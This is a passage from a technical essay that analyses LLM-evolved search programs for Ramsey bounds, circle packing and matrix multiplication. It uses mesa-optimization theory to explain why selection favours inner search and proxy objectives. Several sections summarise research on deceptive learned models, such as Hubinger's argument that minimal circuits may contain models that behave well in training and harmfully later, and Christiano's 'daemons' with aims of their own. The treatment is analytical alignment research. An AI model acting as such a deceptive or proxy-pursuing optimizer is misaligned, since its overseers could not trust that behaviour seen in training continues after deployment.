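where $t$ is the number of iterations since the last improvement or kick. The rule has a large effect on the chance of accepting a change with $\Delta E = 2$:

| Iterations without improvement | Temperature | Chance of acceptance |
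|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 250 or more | 2.75 | 0.48 |

This search stays close to hill-climbing while it makes progress and becomes more random the longer it is stuck, unlike annealing on a fixed cooling schedule. The $R(3,11)$ program similarly adjusts its temperature according to the gap between the current score and the best one.

Such tuning is usually feedback, not a second search. The program measures its progress and adjusts a setting by a formula, without comparing alternative settings. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the tuning is therefore part of an optimizer and not an additional one. The $R(4,10)$ program comes closer to learning. It samples cyclic graphs by including each distance with a certain probability, and when a graph does well, it raises the probabilities of the distances in that graph. Later samples concentrate on combinations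 that have worked.

The third level involves actual comparisons. One example is the trial runs in the $R(3,13)$ program. Another is the $R(4,17)$ program, which holds what the summary calls a tournament between different groupings of the distances before it begins annealing. The $R(3,18)$ program can build a graph of a given size by using a cyclic graph, dividing the vertices into blocks with separate rules for edges within and between them, or adding a vertex to the best graph so far. When the $R(4,6)$ program stalls, it starts again from a new cyclic graph if the current graph has many violations. If the graph has few, it flips 25 percent of the edges and continues.

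The $R(4,7)$ program runs its own evolutionary search. It keeps a population of cyclic graphs, combines and mutates them, and preserves the best, then passes the best graph to a tabu search. Unlike the outer search that produced the program, this inner search varies lists of distances and needs no language model.

### Inside a circle-packing solver

The solver that Lange and colleagues evolved for the 26-circle problem has a similar structure, but it also uses gradients. It represents a packing as 78 numbers, namely 26 radii and 52 coordinates. Then it does the following:

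1. It puts nine circles near the corners, near the midpoints of the sides and at the centre, spreads the other 17 over two rings, and shifts them all slightly at random.
2. It runs the gradient-based solver SLSQP on all 78 numbers together, for up to 600 iterations.
3. It begins 250 annealing steps. In 70 percent of them, on average, it moves between two and five circles by random amounts. In the others, it rotates a ring of circles around the centre.
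4. After each move it runs SLSQP again, for up to 150 iterations, and only then applies the acceptance rule to the result.
5. It runs SLSQP once more on the best packing it has found, for up to 1,000 iterations.

The gradient method runs inside every annealing step, so the annealing compares only packings that SLSQP has already improved. Specialists call this combination basin hopping. Each step requires far more computation than flipping an edge in a graph, so the program runs only 250 steps.

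The temperature starts at 0.05 and falls by half a percent per step. At first, the program accepts a packing whose sum is lower by 0.1 with probability $e^{-0.1/0.05}$, or 0.135. Without any resets, the temperature ends near 0.014, and even then the program accepts a packing worse by 0.01 about half the time. The best results on this problem differ by around 0.001, so the acceptance rule hardly distinguishes between good packings and mainly keeps the search away from bad ones. SLSQP makes the fine improvements, and the program stores the best packing in a separate variable so that it cannot be lost.

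The solver also adjusts its own settings during a run. The random moves shrink by 0.1 percent per step, and if more than 62 steps pass without a new best packing, the program resets both the temperature and the size of the moves to their starting values. The outer search sets those starting values between runs, and it had adjusted some of the same settings. According to comments in the code, the language model slowed the cooling "for broader search" and greatly increased the number of annealing steps.

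Other systems produced similar solvers. A program in *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) tries several starting layouts, computes the best radii for each set of centres by linear programming, refines the centres by hill-climbing with a temperature schedule, and finishes with SLSQP. One in *Escher-Loop* (2026) starts from a staggered grid and takes 140,000 annealing steps to reach a sum of 2.63522. Its opening comment nevertheless contains the label "Constructor-based", which may well be left over from the initial program.

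The record-setting run in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* shows how much each change to a solver added. The initial solver scored 59.39, the total of the radii over 12 packing problems, and the successful changes raised it as follows:

| Round | Main additions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basin hopping and a final SLSQP polish | 59.49 |
| 2 | Adaptive moves and a pool of good packings | 59.66 |
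| 4 | Hexagonal starting layouts and combinations of packings | 59.90 |
| 5 | Parallel searches that exchange good packings | 59.96 |
| 7–12 | More layouts, a more exact polish and specialized moves | 59.98 |

The largest gain came in the round that added hexagonal starting layouts. Twenty of the Ramsey programs also start from a structured arrangement, a cyclic graph. But most rounds changed several things at once, and there was only one run, so the gains do not measure how much each idea contributed.

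### How much was new

Nagda and colleagues argue that the Ramsey programs differ materially from earlier methods, though they often start from the same kinds of graph. They point out that the programs typically chain several heuristics or run them in parallel, which many human-designed searches do not, and use custom shortcuts to estimate the number of violations. They say the $R(4,10)$ program in particular seems to be absent from the literature. Its predecessor was a systematic branch-and-bound search through cyclic graphs. They also note that their $R(4,6)$ program resembles an earlier search by the mathematician Geoffrey Exoo.

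The older work contains more of these parts than their comparison suggests. They contrast the evolved heuristics with the "standard simulated annealing" behind earlier records, including those for $R(4,13)$ and $R(4,14)$. But in *New Lower Bounds for 28 Classical Ramsey Numbers*, Exoo and Tatarevic (2015) used tabu search as their basic method, with a list of about 1,000 recent graphs, and annealing as an alternative. Exoo and Tatarevic also changed the weights during the run to follow a moving average of the violations. They restricted the annealing to edges that belonged to a violation and restarted it from the current graph when the temperature reached zero. For $R(4,13)$, they even began with the same 127-vertex graph.

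The adaptive weights, tabu lists, targeted changes and reheating in the evolved programs therefore all had close precedents. The edge memory and learned probabilities look more original as methods for Ramsey graphs, though adjusting sampling probabilities towards successful candidates is an old technique in optimization. The outer search mostly contributed the choice and combination of parts for each Ramsey number, along with details such as the two-stage filter. This was useful because a program that succeeds for one Ramsey number generally does not succeed for another.

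The combinations' contribution to the new records is harder to determine. In 2015, Exoo and Tatarevic thought their bounds for $R(4,13)$ to $R(4,16)$ could be raised, but expected this to take years of processor time with their method. Nagda and colleagues do not run the older searches with the same amount of computation as the new ones, so some of the improvement may come from faster code or more computation. They also could not compare methods for several Ramsey numbers, because the earlier record-holders had published their graphs but not the searches that found them.

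The circle-packing solvers are also recombinations. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* describes a run that added basin hopping, hexagonal layouts and parallel populations to the initial solver, and calls these additions genuine algorithmic innovations rather than parameter tuning. They did change how the solver worked, but all three were already familiar methods.

Cremer's results suggest that a language model will assemble such a search without an evolutionary loop. His coding agent combined tabu lists, adaptive temperatures and random kicks into searches that improved two Ramsey bounds, although he supplied some of the ideas himself, including one from a packing competition. The agent took under two hours to find its first improvement, a graph that raised the bound for $R(8,10)$ from 343 to 344. In separate chat sessions, GPT-6 Pro found three more graphs that prove the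 same bound. The one-sentence prompt asked for a better bound and did not mention search.

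## Why selection favours programs that search at run time

An outer search can raise its scores by finding better fixed answers or by finding programs that search for good answers at run time. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al.) includes a small model of this choice that applies to evolved programs with few changes.

### Dividing effort between two searches

Suppose a program has to handle $N$ instances of a task, such as $N$ different mazes, and each instance needs a completely different solution. Effort again comes in bits of optimization power. In the model of Hubinger and colleagues, the outer search settles on the value of $x$ that gives each instance the most effort in total:

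$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

- $P$ is the total optimization power of the outer search, roughly proportional to the number of training steps or, here, to the number of programs it tries.
- $x$ is the optimization power that the evolved program applies to each instance when it runs.
- $f(x)$ is the effort the outer search needs to produce a program capable of $x$ bits. It cannot exceed $P$.
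- $x^*$ is the best value of $x$.

The outer search uses $f(x)$ bits to build the inner search and the remaining $P - f(x)$ to tune the program's answers directly. The tuning has to cover all $N$ instances, so each gets only a share of those bits. The inner search runs again for each instance and contributes all $x$ bits to it.

Take $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x$, so that each bit of inner search costs ten bits of outer search. The outer search can then afford at most 100 bits of inner search, and each instance receives

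$$\frac{1{,}000 - 10x}{N} + x = \frac{1{,}000}{N} + x\left(1 - \frac{10}{N}\right).$$

If $N$ is below 10, the bracket is negative, so any inner search lowers the total. If $N$ is above 10, it is positive, so all the effort should go into inner search.

| Instances ($N$) | Bits per instance without inner search | Bits per instance with all effort on inner search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
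| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

Hubinger and colleagues give biological evolution as an example. Plants rely on fixed responses, which have to stay simple because evolution must tune them for a wide range of situations. Animals with nervous systems can work out a response to the situation they are in. Chess and Go also have too many positions to store a move for each, and the best programs for them in 2019 used a tree search that people had built in.

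### How much depends on the assumptions

The switch at $N = 10$ is sudden because $f$ is assumed to be linear. If instead $f(x) = x^2/10$, each additional bit of inner search adds more to $f(x)$ than the one before, so the best amount rises gradually, from 5 bits at $N = 1$ to 100 bits at $N = 20$.

For evolved code, it is probably more realistic to assume that a search loop takes a fixed number of bits to find than to use either formula. A working annealing loop takes some effort to get, but going from a thousand steps to a million then means changing one number. Suppose the outer search uses $F$ bits to find a loop that can supply $X$ bits per instance within the time limit. Adding the loop takes $F/N$ bits of tuning away from each of the $N$ instances and gives back $X$, so it helps when $N > F/X$. With $X = 20$, which is the value of picking the best of a million random candidates, a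 loop that takes 50 bits to find gives a net gain from three instances upwards, and one that takes 10 bits does so even for a single instance.

This matters because many of the runs described so far had only one instance, such as packing 26 circles or finding a graph for one Ramsey number. Under the model, with a linear ratio of ten to one, programs for these tasks would not search at all. They do search because adding search takes little fixed effort and an inner trial takes little computation compared with a call to a language model. Hubinger and colleagues expected most machine-learning systems of their time to rely on fixed heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. This reason applies less to AlphaEvolve, which can spend around 100 hours of computing running a single program.

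The assumption that instances have nothing in common favours inner search, and the result is very sensitive to it. If a fifth of the tuning in the linear example carries over to every instance, inner search is never the better choice, however large $N$ is. Each bit of inner search still replaces ten bits of tuning, but two of those ten would have helped every instance. Real tasks often share structure. For instance, a hexagonal starting layout can help with many different numbers of circles. Hubinger and colleagues concede that their definition of $N$ is vague because instances can share high-level features and differ in the details.

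Running time also limits $x$. Each extra bit gained by random sampling doubles the number of candidates needed, so 100 bits would take about $10^{30}$ candidates. Gradient descent and other methods that exploit structure need far fewer, but a program still has to stop at its time limit. If the limit allows 20 bits, the best total at $N = 100$ falls from 100 bits to 28, still well above the 10 bits available without inner search.

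The model also treats bits of outer and inner search as interchangeable, but in practice an outer bit may decide between two kinds of layout while an inner bit shifts one circle slightly. Nobody could measure $P$ or $f(x)$ in a real run, and Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy. It is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect. Varied instances, search code that is easy to find, and long time limits should all lead to more inner search.

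### Search as a short description of a solution

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can compress a solution, and this argument applies even when a program has to solve only one problem. For example, a program that has to output a path through one long maze can list every turn, or it can run a general pathfinding algorithm on the maze. The list grows with the length of the path, but the algorithm stays the same size. If every turn is a choice between two directions, the list takes one bit per turn. A pathfinder of 500 characters takes 4,000 bits, so it is shorter than the list once the path has more than 4,000 turns. An outer search that prefers short programs might therefore select a program that can solve any maze, even though it scored programs on only one maze.

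The compression argument requires structure in the task. A classifier trained on random noise, for example, has no pattern to exploit and can only memorize. The argument also requires a preference for short programs. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a post about neural networks, claims that the argument is much weaker if programs have a fixed amount of computation and the training process does not strongly favour short descriptions.

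Evaluators for evolved programs usually score the result and ignore the length of the code. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the best program in a typical mathematical run was a third longer than the initial program and had 1.7 times as many numerical constants, so there is little sign of strong pressure towards short code. But the language model has to write out everything a program stores, which limits how much it can store in practice. The model could hardly have written out the 50,000 values of the step function that AlphaEvolve found for one inequality, but it could write a gradient-based search that computed them.

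### Pressures against inner search

A penalty on running time has the opposite effect to a penalty on length. If slow programs lose points, selection favours programs that store useful rules the outer search has worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect such a penalty to discourage mesa-optimizers, which is why time limits are a possible safeguard. But search mode only caps running time, so a program that finishes in one second scores no higher than an equally good one that uses the full 1,000 seconds. Selection therefore does not work against a search that fits within the limit.

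Even so, a good rule can outperform search. In one contest run that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, a program estimated a score for many possible graph sizes and chose the best. An edit replaced most of this scan with a formula for the size, and the program's score went up.

Another obstacle is what Hubinger and colleagues call *reachability*. Gradient descent and classical genetic algorithms improve a system in small steps, so they can find a search algorithm only if the partly built versions along the way also do fairly well. Half an annealing routine is usually useless. A language model can avoid this problem by writing the whole routine at once. Pelleriti and colleagues show an edit that replaced a three-line file containing only a placeholder comment with a 127-line program that ran up to 40,000 steps of gradient-based optimization.

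Finally, selection favours evolved search less when people have already written a strong search around the evolved part, which may then only need to supply an objective. In FunSearch's cap-set programs, for example, the greedy loop was already in place, so another search inside the evolved function would have offered little selective advantage.

### The minimal-circuit debate

If a time penalty discourages search, a strong enough penalty might eliminate it. Hubinger and colleagues make a "speculative conjecture" along these lines, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is its number of gates, which measures how much computation it does, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of gates.

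Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, had asked about a narrower class of programs, which he called daemons. A daemon has aims of its own and does its task well only because this serves those aims. Christiano suspected that a daemon does unnecessary work. If it has to reason about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. He had no proof, and pointed out that a daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller circuit.

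In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that a minimal circuit might still optimize for subgoals. A circuit that had to spread its genes as well as humans do could save computation by pursuing food and allies directly, and would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and said his argument was plausible only for daemons that do a task as a means to something else. The broader conjecture therefore looks doubtful, because a circuit that pursues subgoals is still an optimizer.

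Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the narrower hope fails:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the fastest method is to train a model on some data and then run it. Classifying images on the basis of new examples might be one.
2. Suppose that for one of these tasks, the training finds a deceptive model, meaning one that does well in training but behaves harmfully later.
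3. Combine all the tasks into one large task.
4. The minimal circuit for the large task has to include the training procedure, so it produces the deceptive model whenever that one task comes up.

The quickest method of finding a model doesn't generally find the model that runs fastest. Selecting the outer program for speed therefore doesn't guarantee that the models it trains won't do extra reasoning.

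One commenter objected that a fast program could store a good policy for each task and use a few conditions to pick the right one, instead of learning. Hubinger replied that stored answers take up more space as tasks are added, whereas the resources a learning algorithm needs per task stay constant. His example was minimizing an arbitrary convex function, which has no local minima apart from the global one. He said he would be surprised if any method were faster than gradient descent over all such functions. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail on infinitely many inputs, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat general-purpose search.

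Hubinger assumes in step 1 that the fastest solution involves search, so his argument cannot establish that it does. The exchange about convex functions is more relevant to evolved programs. It is hard to see what set of stored rules could replace the linear programming step in a circle-packing solver for every arrangement of centres. Evolved programs are also far from minimal, so even a proof of the conjecture would have little bearing on them.

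### How trial and error can guide selection

Inner search can improve a finished program's answers, and it can also help the outer search find good programs. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated the second benefit in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, using simulated organisms that evolve and also learn during their lives. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

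Each organism has 20 genes that control 20 connections in a neural network. A gene with the value 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? lets the organism experiment. Only the network with all 20 connections has any value. Turney (1996), in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details of the simulation:

1. The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, each gene is ? with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.25, and 0 with probability 0.25.
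2. Every organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its ? genes and stops if it finds the right network.
3. An organism that needs $i$ guesses has fitness $F = 1 + 19(1{,}000 - i)/1{,}000$. Fitness is therefore 20 for an organism born with the right network and 1 for one that never finds it.
4. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Children inherit the genes, including the ?s, but not the settings that their parents discovered.

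Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection cannot favour partial solutions. There are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, and 50 generations contain only 50,000 organisms. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes (1s) and ten left to guessing (?s) has a one in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, and about a 62 percent chance over 1,000 guesses. Replacing a ? with a 1 doubles the chance per guess, so selection can favour partial solutions. An organism with any incorrect gene (0) cannot succeed, however, and only about three in 1,000 organisms in the first generation have no 0s.

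The 0s disappeared within about 20 generations (Houghton 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*). After 50 generations, 55 percent of the genes were 1s and 45 percent were ?s. According to Turney, average fitness was about 11.6, compared with about 1 without learning.

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They explained that mating would break up the right combination, so a successful organism would have fewer than one successful child on average. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed that this explanation is wrong because the expected number is $20/19$, slightly more than one, so the right combination can spread once it appears. In their simulations without learning, the right combination took over the population within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs.

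The correction weakens the claim that learning was necessary, but learning still made a large difference. A run of 150 generations produces 150,000 organisms, and the same number of independent random draws would have about a 13 percent chance of hitting the target at least once. So the successes without learning seem to have come from organisms that hit the target by chance and then spread, whereas learning let selection approach the target gradually.

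Something similar probably happens in program search. A program may start from a promising arrangement of circles but get the exact positions slightly wrong. If it has no inner search, the circles overlap and the evaluator rejects the packing. An inner search can correct the positions and get the program a high score, so the good arrangement survives into later programs. The evaluator then effectively scores the arrangement by the best packing the inner search can reach from it.

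The parallel is limited because, in search mode, the next program also inherits the best construction found so far, whereas Hinton and Nowlan's organisms inherited nothing their parents had learned. Hinton and Nowlan note that organisms must be able to recognize success when learning before the Baldwin effect can begin. Similarly, an evolved program needs an inner objective before its search can help.

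Turney describes a later phase of the Baldwin effect in which selection replaces learning with fixed traits, because learning takes time and energy. In longer simulations by Inman Harvey, the share of ? genes continued to fall for hundreds of generations, although mutation and chance kept it above zero. In program search, the counterpart would be a program that stores the result of an earlier search. Selection for storing the result is weaker under a fixed time limit, because a program loses nothing by searching again as long as it reliably reaches the same score.

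### Gradient descent from simple arithmetic

The simulation gave its organisms the ability to learn, but *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether evolution could produce a learning algorithm. It used random edits and no language model. Each program had three functions: `Setup` prepared the memory, `Predict` produced an answer, and `Learn` ran after every training example with access to the correct answer. The programs were built from mathematical operations usually taught by the end of high school, excluding derivatives.

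One experiment closely matches the allocation model. The programs had to reproduce the output of small neural networks with random weights. With one network to imitate, evolution found the right formula and stored the network's weights as constants. With 100 networks, no single set of constants could work for all, and evolution produced code that learned the weights by gradient descent, including backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight affects the error. But Real and colleagues had made this experiment easier by allowing only the operations such a network needs and fixing the lengths of the functions. They also began with random instructions, not empty programs.

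In a harder experiment, evolution started with empty programs that had to learn to tell two kinds of small images apart. The programs could use 58 operations for prediction and learning. The best resulting program calculated its gradients correctly and rescaled each to the same length. After Real and colleagues tuned its constants, it classified 84.1 percent of test images correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for a standard two-layer neural network.

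These experiments show that selection can assemble an optimizer from simple arithmetic, without a language model that can already write one. They do not show that search emerges whenever it would help. The evaluator called `Learn` after each of thousands of examples and supplied the correct answers, so the task clearly favoured programs that learn.

Selection also adapted the optimizer to the amount of training. Real and colleagues started another set of runs from a working gradient-descent program. When programs could make only 10 passes over 800 examples, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that decreased over time, a common way to speed up training. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 runs did.

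### What raises scores in recorded runs

Pelleriti and colleagues provide evidence from systems that use language models. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 different programs from 121 runs of four systems. The tasks are six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used one of five language models.

A language model compared each program with its parent and assigned the edit to one or more of nine types: hyperparameter tuning, local refinement, architectural change, composition, efficiency, bug fix, external dependency, pruning and refactoring. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5 percent of the edits.

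The most common type of edit was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numerical settings but not the algorithm. Edits to external dependencies were rare, but their odds of raising the score were 3.58 times those of other edits. For example, if 20 percent of other edits raised the score, 47 percent of dependency edits would. The odds ratio was 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural edits.

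The figure of 3.58 covers all edits that add or remove an external library, and Pelleriti and colleagues do not count how many of the 104 edits added an optimizer, so it does not show the benefit of importing a solver. They also report that this is the only category whose automatic labels failed the check against human labels. Their printed example does add an optimizer, but that edit replaced an almost empty file, so nearly any working program would have raised the score.

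Weak parent programs may explain part of the high ratio more generally. Edits to external dependencies were only 1.34 times as common among edits that set a new best score for their run as among all edits. This suggests many dependency edits improved weak programs without beating the best program in the run.

The tuning experiment by Pelleriti and colleagues is more informative. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, asked a language model to pick out up to eight numerical settings in each, and tuned these settings without changing the rest of the code. They chose the values by *Bayesian optimization*, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, and gave each program 24 trials with the original evaluator. Tuning improved 22 of the programs. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best score of their entire run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a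 run on a problem about placing points in a triangle had reached 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

So the later rounds of these runs mostly achieved what a short tuning procedure could have done. The language model was supposed to look for settings such as cooling rates, step sizes, restarts and iteration counts, many of which control an inner search. The tuning procedure could raise the number of restarts up to tenfold and the number of iterations up to fivefold, so some of the improvement may come from doing more inner search, provided the program still finished in time. This fits the idea that programs aren't penalized for extra search within the time limit, since a program that already contains a search loop can search more if a single number is changed.

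The outer search seems to make such changes inefficiently. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines it added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. One run removed a cooling rate of 0.99992 and put it back at least twice.

However, more inner search was not always better. In the same run, or another on the same problem, an edit cut the number of restarts from 35 to 25 and lengthened each one from 250,000 to 280,000 steps, reducing the total from 8.75 million steps to 7 million. The edit also deleted a final round of random moves. The score rose, but with so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell which one helped.

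### The language model's familiarity with search code

Evolved programs might contain search only because language models often write it. If 80 percent of the proposed programs search, and they survive at the same rate as the others, about 80 percent of the surviving programs will search too. Selection favours search only if programs that search survive more often than those that don't, which a count of the survivors alone cannot show.

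The evidence suggests that either selection or a language model's familiarity with search methods can be enough to produce programs that search. Real and colleagues evolved gradient descent without a language model, although they gave the programs a function to put it in. Cremer's coding agent assembled a sophisticated search without an evolutionary loop. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* warns that knowledge of the subject can produce gains that researchers credit to the evolutionary method.

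In systems like AlphaEvolve, selection probably works together with the language model's familiarity with standard search methods. Familiarity lets the model add a search loop in perhaps a single edit, whereas AutoML-Zero needed millions of random edits. Selection then keeps the loop if it raises the score. Familiarity may also explain why so many of the evolved solvers combine the same standard methods, while selection better explains settings that suit a particular problem and time limit.

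A direct test would compare the share of searching programs among all proposals with their share among the programs that survive. It would also vary the number of instances and the time limit, since the allocation model predicts more search as either increases. EvoTrace includes the code, parent and score of every recorded program, along with many programs that the systems rejected. Researchers could therefore make the first comparison without new runs, but they would first have to identify which programs search, because Pelleriti and colleagues classified the edits and did not record this.

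## Objectives written in code and how they differ from the evaluator's score

An evolved program that searches has to compare its candidates, and it usually does this by scoring them with a short function in its source code. Anyone can read that function, delete a penalty or put in a different target, and run the program again to see what changes.

Nobody can do this directly with a neural network that has learned to search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that programmers do not specify a mesa-objective. The base optimizer chooses a system by what the system does, and accepts whatever objective lies behind it:

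$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters or the text of an evolved program, and $\pi_\theta$ is the resulting behaviour. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first formula, so it affects selection only through behaviour. The same is true when an evaluator runs programs and scores their output. With evolved programs, however, the language model proposing the edits reads the code, including the inner objective, and can rewrite it.

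Hubinger and colleagues give an example of two objectives that produce the same behavior in training. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamp light will both press the button as often as they can. If the two systems were readable programs, a reader could tell them apart by looking at the code that compares options.

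An objective that can be read in the code may still be the wrong one. A successful evolved program's inner objective can differ a good deal from the score used to select it.

### The loss in AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices needs 64 multiplications of numbers. Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, needs 49. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years.

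The evolved program does not multiply matrices itself. It searches for a recipe, which consists of $R$ products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and the entries of the answer are weighted sums of these products. A recipe is correct if its weights satisfy

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r,$$

where $u_r$, $v_r$ and $w_r$ are the three lists of 16 weights that belong to product $r$. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next, and $T$ is a fixed array of $16^3 = 4{,}096$ numbers that encodes matrix multiplication. The number of products, $R$, is the rank. For $R = 48$, the program has to find 2,304 complex weights.

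The evaluator runs the program from many random starts and on several matrix sizes. It rounds every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, so numerical error cannot make a wrong recipe look right. The score depends on the lowest rank the program achieves for each size and on the share of starts that achieve it.

Gradient descent cannot work with this score. A small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the score is flat almost everywhere and has no slope to follow. The program therefore lowers a different quantity, its loss. People wrote the first version, which measured only how far the recipe was from reproducing $T$. Novikov and colleagues print a later version, the product of 15 mutations. In mathematical notation, its loss at step $t$ is

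$$L_t = \lVert T + \varepsilon_t - \hat{T} \rVert^2 + a_t\, c_t\, D + b\, V.$$

- The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between $T$ and $\hat{T}$, the array that the current weights produce. The program adds fresh random noise $\varepsilon_t$ to the target at every step. Because the error is squared, the noise raises the average loss by a constant and leaves the best recipe where it was. It only makes the individual steps less regular.
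- $D$ is the discretization loss, which measures how far the weights lie from integers and half-integers.
- The factor $a_t$ grows steadily from zero to a final value of at most 0.1. Early in the run the weights can take almost any value, and later the loss pulls them towards round numbers.
- The factor $c_t = h + (1-h)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos \pi p_t)$ makes this pull weaker and stronger in turn. The run has four equal cycles, and $p_t$ is the fraction of the current one that has passed. In each cycle $c_t$ falls from 1 to $h$, then jumps back to 1.
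- $V$ is the average squared size of the weights, and $b$ is at most 0.01. This term discourages large values.

The code gives ranges for $b$, $h$ and the final value of $a_t$ instead of single numbers, so different runs can use noticeably different losses. In some runs, the pull towards round numbers may be close to zero.

The rank, which is the number of products in the recipe, does not appear in the loss. A gradient step changes the weights of those products but not their number.

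A single pair of weights is enough to show how the loss and the evaluator disagree. Suppose that two weights in a recipe must multiply to 1:

| Weights | Correct after rounding? | Average distance from an integer | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 1/2 | Yes | 0.25 | 2.13 |
| 0.3 and 10/3 | No | 0.32 | 5.60 |

All three pairs give a reconstruction error of zero. The evaluator accepts the first two and scores them equally, while the loss is lower for 1 and 1. The third pair fails because 0.3 rounds to 0.5 and 10/3 rounds to 3.5, which multiply to 1.75. A program that lowered only the reconstruction error could stop at such a pair and get no credit. The extra terms presumably help for this reason, although they measure something the evaluator does not reward. Novikov and colleagues had asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt, so the idea behind $D$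 probably came from them.

### A Ramsey energy and a score for size

The evolved Ramsey programs minimize an energy, a weighted count of the cliques and independent sets that a valid graph must not contain. The evaluator in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* scores something else. Each program returns a main graph and may add a larger "prospect" graph. If the main graph contains any violation, the score is $-1$. If it is valid, the score is its number of vertices, doubled if it ties the record and quadrupled if it beats it. A larger prospect graph earns a bonus of up to half a point,

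$$\frac{1}{2}\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{violations expected in a random graph}}\right).$$

The record graph for $R(3,13)$ had 59 vertices. Ignoring the bonus, a valid graph scores 58 with 58 vertices, 118 with 59 and 240 with 60. Suppose a program returns a valid 59-vertex graph together with a prospect on 60 vertices. A random 60-vertex graph has about 4,280 violations, nearly all of them triangles. A prospect with 100 violations earns a bonus of 0.488, and one with a single violation earns 0.4999. Going from 100 violations to 1 therefore raises the score by only about 0.012. The energy, with all weights at 1, falls from 100 to 1, so it can guide the search while the score barely changes. Removing the last violation raises the score from about 118.5 to 240.

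The program for $R(3,13)$ also changes the weights in its energy as it runs, which can reverse its ranking of two graphs. Suppose graph A has three triangles and no independent sets of size 13, while graph B has no triangles and four such sets. With both weights at 1, A has the lower energy, 3 against 4. If the program doubles the weight of triangles, B has the lower energy, 4 against 6. Changing the weights affects which graphs the program tries, but an energy of zero still means a valid graph as long as both weights are positive.

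Nagda and colleagues also call their evaluator score a proxy, because their actual goal is a large valid graph. The bonus and the multipliers are meant to guide the outer search, much as the energy guides the inner one.

### Why selection supplies proxies

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. One form of this is *proxy alignment*, in which the mesa-optimizer optimizes a stand-in for the base objective.

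Their example is a robot trained to clean floors. One robot might maximize the number of dusty floors it has swept. It cleans well in training, but if it can scatter the dust and sweep again, it will. Another might maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and then find that the soil in a potted plant is a richer source than the floor. The first robot cleans the floor as a side effect of pursuing its proxy, while the second does so as a means to its proxy. The Ramsey energy resembles the first case, since a program that removes violations ends up with larger valid graphs.

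Hubinger and colleagues argue that selection favours proxies because they save computation. A system that pursued the base objective directly would have to work out, every time it ran, which features of its situation promote that objective, and it could get this wrong. The base optimizer can do this work once, in advance, by selecting a system that pursues features which reliably go together with a high score. The system can then spend its own computation on making better plans. They give the example of human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than feeling pain.

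The argument holds only if the relationship between the proxy and the base objective is fairly stable. It need not be perfect, because a slightly wrong proxy can still lead to a better score if it frees enough computation. Hubinger and colleagues add that a penalty on running time makes search less likely, but where search occurs anyway, it favours proxies that are quick to compute over objectives that match the base objective more closely. Evolved search programs nearly always run under a time limit, so they should be good places to look for proxies.

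Evolved programs also need proxies for a reason that has little to do with cost, which is that many scores have no slope. Georgiev and colleagues met this when they asked how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. They could have scored an arrangement by the number of touching cylinders, but then a near miss would be worth no more than a wide one. For cylinders of radius 1, they instead minimized

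$$\sum_{i<j} (2 - d_{ij})^2,$$

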